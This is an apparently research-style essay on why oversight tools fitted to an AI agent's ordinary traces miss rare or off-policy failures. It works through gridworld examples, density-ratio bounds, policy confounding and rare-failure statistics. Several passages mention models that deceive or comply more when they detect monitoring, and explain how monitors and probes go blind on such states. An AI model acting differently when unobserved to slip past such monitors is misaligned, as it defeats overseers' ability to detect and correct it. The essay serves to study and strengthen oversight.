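# Coverage gaps in oversight tools fitted only to an AI agent's normal behaviour

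## Agents, traces and the tools fitted to them

An AI agent is a program that acts, takes in the result, and acts again. It may steer a character in a video game or, if it runs on a language model, edit files and send email. Nobody can tell what such an agent will do by reading the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so people rely on *oversight tools*, which are explanations and monitors that help them predict, understand or flag its behaviour. To build most of these tools, someone runs the agent, records what happens, and fits a simpler model or a classifier to the record. But the record holds mostly ordinary situations, and overseers care most about the unusual ones where the agent may fail. The *coverage gap* is the difference between a tool's accuracy on the situations in its fitting data and its accuracy on important situations that were rare or missing in that data.

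### States on a small board

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is a move it can make there, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a gridworld simple enough to check by hand. Each move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Our example board has seven columns and five rows, with the start in the middle of the left edge and the goal in the middle of the right edge. We write (3, 1) for the cell in column 3, row 1, counting rows from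 the bottom.

Suppose training has produced this policy: go straight in row 3, diagonally down in rows 4 and 5, diagonally up in row 2, and straight in row 1. The rule for row 1 is faulty because an agent there runs along the bottom edge and misses the goal, even from (3, 1), where a diagonal route is still open. Nobody who watches the agent will notice the fault, because every trace is the same walk along row 3.

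| Row | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 | Col 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | unreachable | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off |
| 4 | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | on (start) | on | on | on | on | on | on (goal) |
| 2 | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | unreachable | unreachable | off | off | off | off | off |

The labels follow the division that Witty and colleagues propose. Fix a small probability $\alpha$.

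- The *on-policy* states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those the agent encounters with probability greater than $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from its usual starting points.
- The reachable states, $S_{\text{reachable}}$, are those that some policy or other would encounter with probability greater than $\alpha$ from the same starting points. The *off-policy* states are the reachable ones that this agent's policy leaves out: $S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}$.
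- The *unreachable* states are all the remaining valid ones: $S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$.

That gives 7 on-policy cells, 22 off-policy cells and 6 unreachable ones. The unreachable cells are in the left-hand corners because the agent cannot climb or drop faster than one row per column. The original board also has a wall, with a third unreachable region behind it. An agent could stand at (1, 5), and the policy has an action for it, but nobody will see that action unless they move the starting point. $S$ contains only valid states, meaning those that the environment's own rules cover, so a screen of random pixels is not an unreachable state of a video game.

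These labels depend on the finished policy, not on its training. Witty and colleagues point out that a gridworld agent that merely keeps a table of values could visit every off-policy cell while it explores, and later act perfectly in all of them without having generalised. They therefore reserve the word "extrapolation" for good performance in unreachable states, which they test in the Atari game Amidar. An off-policy state may be familiar to the agent from training but entirely new to an oversight tool fitted to the finished agent's traces.

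The threshold $\alpha$ starts to matter when the agent's moves are partly random. Suppose the floor is wet, and on one move in a hundred the agent slides diagonally down whatever move it chose. It now lands on (2, 2) in 1% of runs. To land on (3, 1) it has to slip twice in a row, which happens in one run in 10,000. With $\alpha = 0.001$, only (2, 2) is on-policy, but with $\alpha = 0.00001$, both cells are.

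### When the state is a transcript

The same terms apply to language models. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines them for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The state is every token so far, including prompts, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. Larger units are more convenient for agents that use tools. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models for agentic work, treats an action as one whole completion, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or both. The state is everything in the model's context window at that step: the task, the conversation and the outputs of earlier tool calls. In both definitions, the state is the transcript so far. Software around the model sometimes shortens or rewrites a long transcript between steps, in which case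 the state is the version the model receives.

The probability threshold needs more care here than on the board. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so without a threshold every continuation of a familiar prompt would count as on-policy. A threshold on the probability of whole transcripts would exclude almost everything, since any particular page of text is extremely unlikely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) instead counts a sequence as one the model can generate if each next token's probability exceeds a minimum $\epsilon$. Another option is to sort transcripts into kinds, such as "a refund request" or "a failed test run", and measure how often each kind occurs.

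The boundary between agent and environment is also less obvious. The MiniMax report draws it at the model's output and treats the surrounding software, which manages memory and routes tool calls, as environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts that software as part of the policy. This choice can change how a state is classified. A transcript that only different surrounding software could produce is unreachable under the first definition and off-policy under the second. Some states are classified the same way under both. If a tester writes a few sentences into the model's own turn, some other policy could have written them, so the resulting state is at worst off-policy. If the tester forges a tool output that the real tool never returns, the state is unreachable.

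### Rare states and absent states

A failure can be missing from the fitting data for two reasons, and people often run them together.

A case missing from the traces may belong to the agent's normal distribution but be rare. On the wet board, a thousand traces have only about a 10% chance of including (3, 1). Recording more traces helps, but slowly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies the version of this problem that would arise in monitoring a well-behaved model, with many examples of good conduct and only a handful of bad.

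The failure may also lie outside the normal distribution altogether. On the dry board the agent never enters row 1, however many traces are collected, and the failure appears only after something else changes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) names two such changes, a different spread of starting states and slightly different dynamics, and tries to help a user predict how the agent will behave after them. For language models, the change is often in the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitors that perform poorly on very long inputs and on conversations with many turns.

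The exact border between a very rare state and an off-policy one depends on the choice of $\alpha$. But whether more of the same recording would ever capture the failure is a question of fact, and the answer determines what an overseer should do next. A single concern can cover both cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, want to be ready for a model that behaves dangerously only rarely, or only when it believes it will not be caught. More recording will eventually capture the behaviour if it is merely rare, but not if it depends on the model believing that nobody is checking and every test looks like a test.

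### The other meaning of "off-policy"

In work on language-model monitors, "on-policy" text usually means text sampled from the monitored model, and "off-policy" text means text from a person, a script or another model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses "off-policy" this way for a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies that humans or other companies' models had written in advance.

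Text can be off-policy when the state is on-policy, and the reverse. A spam email that a user pastes into a chat is off-policy text, but the state is on-policy for a model that sorts email, because it processes such transcripts every day. Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a dataset from the monitored model's own replies, but to get lies they had to prompt for them and keep only the samples that a second model judged to fit. The text is the model's own, but the model might never have reached that situation without the prompting. They obtained a verified pair of replies for about 90% of their prompts, and they concede that the result is not strictly on-policy.

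Who wrote the text matters to any tool that looks inside the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models are far more certain of the next token when they continue their own text, with entropy, a measure of the spread of their predictions, three to four times lower than on other text. To control for formatting and subject matter, they kept the same model and chat format and swapped only the assistant's turns for another model's. The internal patterns that track the model's uncertainty still lay in nearly unrelated directions in the two cases. A classifier trained on lies written by others may therefore rely on the wrong internal patterns when the model itself lies, though these measurements concern uncertainty, not deception.

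Tests on borrowed text have a related weakness. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares a model's average loss on a fixed set of responses with its average loss on responses it generates itself, and bounds the difference by $2L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the total variation distance between the two response distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. The bound guarantees similar averages when the distributions are close, but very little when they are far apart.

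### The tools and their data

A *surrogate policy* is a simple, readable model that imitates a complex policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 works that build one, half of them as decision trees. Researchers usually fit the surrogate to the agent's own traces. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) run a trained game-playing agent for 1,000 episodes, record every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit the surrogate to all of these state-action pairs. They present this as a strength because the surrogate then reflects what the agent actually does, and it is a strength for describing ordinary behaviour.

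A *policy summary* is a short selection of the agent's behaviour for a person to watch. HIGHLIGHTS, the example Saulières gives, finds the states where the choice of action matters most, using the agent's estimates of each action's value. It shows each state with the moments before and after it. It can select only from recorded runs.

Other tools describe the network's internals. A *circuit explanation* is a claim that certain internal components, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. Researchers find and check it on a chosen set of inputs. A *feature dictionary* describes the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) using a few entries at a time from a long list of candidate concepts. Tyagi and Heimersheim use one with 16,384 entries for a single layer of a mid-sized model. Researchers fit the dictionary to a large store of activations recorded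 while the model processes text.

Monitors score behaviour as it happens. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for some behaviour or concept. In the simplest kind, the score is $\theta^{\top}a$, where $a$ is the activation vector, perhaps averaged over the text, and $\theta$ is a direction learned from labelled examples. Checkervarty (2026) says in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that these examples are almost always synthetic, because real labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor. So a probe is often fitted to another model's simulations of failure and normal behaviour, which are one step further from deployment than a surrogate's fitting data. Deception probes can start from even narrower data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch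 Them All*, describe the earlier method as using a pair of contrasting instructions and a simple dataset.

A *text-reading monitor* uses only the transcript. It is usually a second language model instructed to grade the first. It may need no additional training, but its developers still use example transcripts to write the instructions and set the alarm level, and those examples are its fitting data.

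### Fidelity and AUROC

Researchers score explanations and detectors differently. For an explanation $\hat\pi$ of a policy $\pi$, *fidelity* is the share of states in some set $D$ on which the two pick the same action:

$$F(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\right].$$

Fidelity depends on the choice of $D$. On the dry board, the surrogates "always go straight" and "always head for the goal's row" both have a fidelity of 100% on the six on-policy cells where the agent still has a move to make. Of the 18 off-policy cells with a move to make, "always go straight" matches the agent on 4 (22%) and "always head for the goal's row" matches it on 14 (78%). The second surrogate is better, but the 4 cells it gets wrong are the bottom row, where the agent has its fault.

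A published fidelity figure should therefore be reported with the set of states it was measured on. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents with graphs, which matched 63.4% of one agent's actions in normal operation and 42.8% when an attacker interfered. The paper attributes the drop to the agent behaving less consistently under attack, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a coverage gap alone. A surrogate with high fidelity on recorded states may still be unable to replace the agent. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) notes that once a surrogate for a language-model agent is acting, its own actions change the inputs it receives.

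Detectors output scores, and the usual summary is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(f(x^{+}) > f(x^{-})\right),$$

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three known failures the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal transcripts 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs, the failure scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Now three failures of an unfamiliar kind arrive and score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. Against the same normal transcripts they win six pairs of twelve. The AUROC is 0.5, and the coverage gap is about 0.42.

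AUROC also doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe in the example misses one of the three known failures and flags one of the four normal transcripts, a false alarm rate far too high for a system that handles millions of conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report the share of positives a probe catches when it may flag only 1% of negatives. A high AUROC can also rest on the wrong cue. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

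These measures let us answer two questions. The first is how large the coverage gap is for each kind of tool when tested on states missing from its fitting data. The second is whether people can close the gap by generating such states on purpose. They could do this by searching for failures with an adversary, altering the state directly, or using a second policy to take the agent into states it would not reach by itself.

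## Why a good fit on normal traces says little about other states

We can calculate how large a coverage gap could be before measuring one. Let $p_{\text{own}}(s)$ be how often the agent is in state $s$ when it follows its own policy, and let $p_{\text{target}}(s)$ be how often $s$ comes up in the situations the overseer cares about, such as next month's traffic, an attack, or the moments before a failure. Let $\ell(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the tool's loss in state $s$. If each mismatch with the agent counts as a loss of 1, a surrogate policy's average loss, or error, is 1 minus its fidelity.

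The tool's error on the target is

$$E_{\text{target}} = \sum_s p_{\text{target}}(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s \frac{p_{\text{target}}(s)}{p_{\text{own}}(s)}\,p_{\text{own}}(s)\,\ell(s) \le C \sum_s p_{\text{own}}(s)\,\ell(s) = C\,E_{\text{own}},$$

where $C$ is the largest value that the ratio $p_{\text{target}}(s)/p_{\text{own}}(s)$ takes in any state. The second step multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{own}}(s)$, and the third replaces every ratio with the largest one.

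The bound is useful when $C$ is small. Suppose refund requests make up 1% of an email agent's transcripts this month and 5% next month, and the mix is otherwise the same. The largest ratio is 5, so a monitor with an error of 0.1% this month will have an error of at most 0.5% next month.

Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025) prove the converse of this bound in *Compositionality in Time Series*, building on an observation by Ben-David and Urner. The ratio never exceeds $C$ if and only if every tool in the class under study has a target error of at most $C$ times its error on normal states. The converse holds because a tool that errs only on states where the ratio exceeds $C$ would have a target error more than $C$ times its error on normal states. Improving on $C$ therefore requires an assumption about which tools the fitting is likely to produce.

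Similar scores from one model on two sets of data don't establish that the sets are alike, because the model's errors may happen to balance out. Hagmann and colleagues tested a forecasting model on real and synthetic intensive-care records, found error ratios of 0.997 and 0.998 in two datasets, and inferred that the synthetic records closely follow the real distribution. But their theorem is about every tool in the class, not just one. Likewise, an overseer whose probe does equally well on normal and unusual transcripts has learned something about that probe but much less about other probes.

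The derivation also assumes that the tool's loss in a given state does not depend on which distribution the state came from. This holds if the agent's policy is fixed and the tool reads the whole state, but it can fail if the tool reads only part of the state.

### A region that holds one state in 10,000

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's normal states come from transcripts in which a search turns up a password the agent was never meant to have, and an oversight tool has an overall error of 0.1%. In a million recorded states, 100 would come from these transcripts and the tool would make 1,000 mistakes. The tool could be wrong on all 100 password states, and they would account for only a tenth of its mistakes.

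If the overseer cares only about the password states, the target distribution lies entirely inside the region and $C$ is 10,000. The bound on the error there is 10,000 × 0.1%, or 1,000%, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 100%. The table shows how far the overall error has to fall before the bound drops below 100%.

| Overall error | Mistakes per million states | Highest possible error on the 100 password states |
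|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1% |

The bound is informative only when the overall error is below 0.01%, the region's share of normal states. To guarantee 99% accuracy inside the region, the tool can make at most one mistake per million normal states. For any region, the bound is the overall error divided by the region's share.

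A test set that includes more of the unusual states can still hide the problem. If password states make up 1% of the test set, $C$ falls to 100 and the bound on the tool's test error is 10%. The error is in fact at most about 1.1%, because at worst the tool is wrong on every password state and keeps its usual 0.1% error rate elsewhere. A tool with that score may still be useless on password states, so the overseer has to score them separately.

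### States absent from the traces

As the region's share of normal states shrinks to zero, the ratio grows without limit. If the target contains even one state that the agent never reaches by itself, $C$ is infinite, and even zero error on the traces guarantees nothing about that state.

If only part of the target is missing from the traces, the overseer can split the calculation. Let $\eta$ be the share of the target that lies in states the agent never visits, and let $C'$ be the largest ratio among the remaining states. Then

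$$E_{\text{target}} \le C' E_{\text{own}} + \eta.$$

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses a term of this kind, $\eta$, for target data outside the range of the training data, and its algorithm depends on $\eta$ being small. If the concern is failures that never show up in normal runs, $\eta$ may instead cover most of the target data.

On the dry board from the introduction, the split bound is correct but gives no reason to prefer one surrogate to the other. Suppose the target is an equal mix of the 24 reachable cells where the agent still has a move to make. The agent visits 6 of them, so $\eta$ is 18/24, or 75%. Both surrogates, "always go straight" and "always head for the goal's row", make no mistakes on the 6 visited cells, so the bound on the target error is 75% for both. Their actual errors are 58% and 17%, respectively.

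Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have the same problem, because they try to learn good policies from a fixed record of past behaviour. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys results that depend on a version of $C$ called the concentrability coefficient. When this coefficient is infinite, no method can consistently improve on the recorded policy without further assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a model imitates recorded behaviour, its error rate on the training distribution carries no guarantee outside it, and once the model is acting, one mistake can lead it into more unfamiliar states.

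Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before they rely on a policy, and to hold off deployment where coverage is poor. This is sensible, but the ratio is hard to estimate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a worst-case theorem by Ben-David and Urner in which the number of unlabelled samples a learner needs grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, even when no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the training data. The survey concludes that useful estimates of the ratio take prohibitively many samples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and the square root is about $10^{47}$. Real text is far more regular than the worst case, but an overseer who wants to use that regularity has to specify it.

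### Why long runs make the ratio worse

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how fast the ratio can grow with the number of steps. If a target policy is at most $C_A$ times as likely as the recorded policy to take any given action, it is at most $C_A^H$ times as likely to produce any given run of $H$ steps. Their example has one state and two actions. The recorded policy picks each action half the time, and the target policy always picks the first. Over 20 steps, the recorded policy produces the target policy's run about once in a million runs, so the ratio for whole runs is about a million. The ratio for single actions is only 2. A method can work with this smaller ratio if it uses the fact that every run passes through the same state.

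Language-model agents mostly lose this advantage because a transcript contains its own history, so runs that have diverged don't reach the same state again. Jiang and Xie note that the ratio can be infinite if the recorded policy isn't random enough, and a trained agent may be close to deterministic in the situations most familiar from training.

The practical solution is to treat transcripts as the same when they differ only in details that don't matter. Nearly every oversight tool does this in some form. For example, a decision tree uses a few variables, and a probe reduces a long text to one number. But a detail may appear irrelevant only because of how the agent normally behaves.

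### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze to show this happening to agents themselves. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then walks right to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. It can always see its location and can remember what it saw earlier.

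Early in training, the agent has to remember the signal all the way to the end. Once trained, it habitually goes up and follows the upper path when the signal is green, and goes down and follows the lower path when the signal is purple. After the first step, the agent's location reveals the signal, so it can choose the correct goal without remembering the signal. The agent's policy, not the maze, created this link between path and signal, and the link holds only while the two habitual paths don't overlap and the agent stays on them.

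Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. To define it, they start with a representation $\Phi(s)$, which keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. A representation is *Markov* if what it keeps is enough to predict rewards and what comes next:

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a), \qquad \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$, where $s'$ is the next state. It is *π-Markov* if the same equations hold for the states that a particular policy $\pi$ visits and the actions $\pi$ takes there. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the location. Under the trained policy, the location alone is π-Markov from the first step on.

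The difference shows up under intervention. A representation is confounded by the policy if

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

for some state and action, or if the same mismatch appears in the predictions of what comes next. The expression $\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s))$ means that someone sets the kept variables by hand and considers every state that shares those values, including states the policy never visits. When the agent follows its habits, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If someone places the agent there without regard to the signal, it may earn 1 or lose 1. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy makes do with fewer variables than the smallest Markov representation, the reduced representation is confounded.

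To see whether this happens in practice, they trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own runs. They tested the agents at intervals in the ordinary maze and in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle, where agents slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Returns rose in both mazes at first, but as the agents settled into their two paths, returns fell in the icy maze and held up in the ordinary one. An agent that had seen green and slipped onto the lower path could no longer pick the right goal.

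The fall in return might have had some other cause, so they also tested directly whether the agents had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze. They gave the policy its remembered observations twice, once unchanged and once with the signal switched from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference at the upper right, the end of the maze where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, further training had removed that effect, and the signal mattered only at the start of the maze.

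The states beyond the ice are off-policy but reachable, because an agent in the ordinary maze could go up on green and then wander down to the lower path. The problem does not depend on memory. In a second maze, Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step. Its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in, and it fails when a diversion sends it to the bottom row. Suau and colleagues also describe a maze in which the clock is irrelevant to the task, but an agent with a fixed route can choose every action from the clock alone because it is always in the same place at the same time.

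### A monitor that reads only the location

Suau and colleagues study agents, not oversight tools. What follows is our own illustration.

A monitor for the trained maze agent might predict the correct goal from the agent's current location and raise an alarm if the agent heads for the other goal. If we fit it to the agent's normal traces, leaving out the starting cell, it learns that the upper path means green and the lower path means purple. It is right on every normal trace, so recording more of them would not reveal any mistakes.

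In the simplest case with ice, every run slips across exactly once. An agent that saw green is then on the lower path, so the monitor predicts purple. The monitor is wrong in every state after the slip. If the agent also relies on its location, it walks to the purple goal and loses 1, and the monitor raises no alarm because both make the same mistake. If the agent remembers the signal and climbs back towards the green goal, the monitor raises an alarm about correct behaviour.

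A coverage check based on locations would miss this. If half of the runs begin with green and half with purple, then half of them are on each path after the ice, just as before, so the density ratio over locations is 1. The bound applied to locations would give an error of zero beyond the ice, but the monitor's actual error there is 100%. The bound fails because it assumes that the correct answer for a given location stays the same, and here it changes. The ratio over full states, which include the signal, is infinite because no normal trace has a green signal on the lower path.

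Giving the monitor the signal as a second input would make a correct monitor possible but wouldn't ensure one. After the first step of a normal trace, the signal and the location always agree, so a monitor that relies on either one gets a perfect score. The recording conditions can leave a similar ambiguity. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately built research model that obeys company rules far more often when it finds signs of monitoring. Traces recorded under visible monitoring may therefore omit what such a model does when monitoring isn't visible.

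### Why the tool may still be right

An infinite $C$ removes a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a tool will fail on unfamiliar states. The bound has to cover every possible tool, including one that is right on every recorded state and wrong on all the others. People don't fit tools like that. Every fitting method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to choose some rules over others that match the data equally well. On the dry board, a method that tends towards "always head for the goal's row" would get most off-policy moves right.

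*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives some theoretical grounds for optimism. It studies regression problems in which the density ratio between the target and original data has no upper limit. If extreme ratios are rare enough, a model fitted only to the original data can be nearly optimal on the target. In the paper's experiments, such a model sometimes beat methods that corrected for the shift using the true ratio. This doesn't hold in general, according to the paper. The result also depends on how the ratio behaves at its extremes, which an overseer usually doesn't know.

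The maze experiments are more direct evidence that the outcome depends on details of training. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of past experience. These agents coped with the ice when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but their performance on it declined when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. PPO agents stopped getting worse on the ice when the researchers replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. The same noise was not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent has to collect a key before it reaches a door.

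Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that an apparently minor choice in the training algorithm can also affect how well an agent does outside the states it usually visits. Some agents learned from the total reward that followed each action, and others from the action's *advantage*, which is that total minus the average for states that look the same to the agent. Both groups did well in the original mazes, but when Suau forced them off their usual paths, the agents trained on advantages still did well and the others did poorly.

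Suau's explanation is that advantages give more weight to unusual cases. In Key2Door, an agent that moves at random already has the key about 83% of the time when it arrives next to the door. For an agent that considers only its location, moving right has an advantage of about 0.31 with the key and −0.70 without it. The rarer case therefore has the larger effect on learning, which makes it harder for the agent to ignore the key. Many PPO implementations cancel this effect by rescaling the advantages in each batch, and Suau suspects this is why PPO did badly in the earlier experiments.

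These results don't clearly support the reply. A large buffer and random actions both work by putting more varied states into the training data, so they are evidence for the importance of coverage at least as much as for helpful inductive bias. The advantage-trained agents also learned from different data than the others, because they kept using a variety of routes through the T-Maze while the others settled on one route per signal. Suau claims no guarantee, and the experiments all use small mazes designed to expose the problem. They also test agents rather than oversight tools, and a tool fitted to a finished agent's traces lacks the agent's early experience.

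Still, two agents with the same task and equally good results in the ordinary maze behaved quite differently on the ice. Similarly, a perfect fit to an overseer's traces doesn't show how accurate a surrogate or probe is on other states. The overseer can only find that out by testing the tool on states the traces lack, whether the tool is a decision tree or a probe used on unfamiliar conversations.

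## What a failure-free record shows about rare failures

Even if every failure that worries an overseer is on-policy, meaning the agent would eventually show it in ordinary use, the overseer's recording may be too short to contain any. A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

### Three divided by the number of runs

If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, people rule out any $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

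$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 2,800 | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
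| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The limit's 95% confidence isn't a 95% probability that the true rate is below $3/n$, because that probability also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before anyone ran the agent.

Real recordings are often near the top of this table. Qian and colleagues fitted their surrogate to 1,000 episodes, so their data may contain no examples of a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of the agent's episodes. States within an episode are not independent, so the safe choice for $n$ is the number of episodes, not the number of states. A humanoid agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes (see "Searching for failure states with an adversary") would have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure.

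Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which a variant of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a true misgrading rate of about one in 930. In their running example, they fine-tuned a model to compare two secret tokens without the time taken leaking information about them. The original and fine-tuned models typically both had no failures in 2,000 runs each, so nobody could tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

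### One limit for a mix of situations

Like the error bounds in the previous section, this limit can be much looser for one kind of situation than for the whole mix. A million independent transcripts without a failure put the agent's overall failure rate below about 3 per million. But if a search turns up a password in only 100 of them, the agent's failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 3%.

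Waymo's driverless cars had a similar problem. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the cars had covered more than 270 million miles through June 2026. By the company's count, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this incident and another in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

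Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have worsened its injury statistics. Cars can have an excellent average over all miles and still handle one uncommon situation badly, especially if the average counts a different kind of outcome. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that these constant changes make definitive conclusions difficult. Driving records aren't evidence about monitors, but pooling an AI agent's runs across model versions also assumes that the old versions fail as often as the new one.

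### Too few failures to fit or test a monitor

A monitor needs examples of failure. If an agent fails once per million traces and an overseer records a million, they will capture one failure on average, with a 37% chance of none ($e^{-1}$), a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. For a 95% chance of at least ten failures, the overseer needs about 16 million traces.

Rare failures are also hard to find. If one trace in a million is a failure, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless traces would return about 1,000 of them for each real failure. Training a better classifier is difficult because there are so few failures to learn from. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that learning to score how close a run is to failure is itself a difficult rare-event problem for the same reason.

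Testing a monitor is no easier. Suppose it catches all ten failures that the overseer set aside for testing. The same calculation for missed failures gives $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$, so the monitor could still miss up to 26% of failures like these. If the overseer has only one failure to test on and the monitor catches it, the limit is 95%. To show that a monitor misses less than 1%, the overseer needs about 300 failures, all caught, which at this failure rate means recording about 300 million traces. Because nearly every trace is harmless, the overseer can measure the monitor's false alarm rate very precisely even with too few failures to tell what share of them it catches.

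### Forecasting from near misses

A run that ends well may still have come close to failing, and an overseer can use that information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be, using a much smaller evaluation, even if nothing went wrong in that evaluation.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model's response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request when someone tries it once and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. Its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful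 answer.

The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries, $S$, score at least that high. For 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 2 in 1,000 for the next. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$.
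3. Extend the line. The worst of $n$ queries should be at about the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$, where $a$ is negative.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three forms. In one of these, the Gumbel form, $\log S$ is close to linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this form, but it is still an assumption about the model and the queries.

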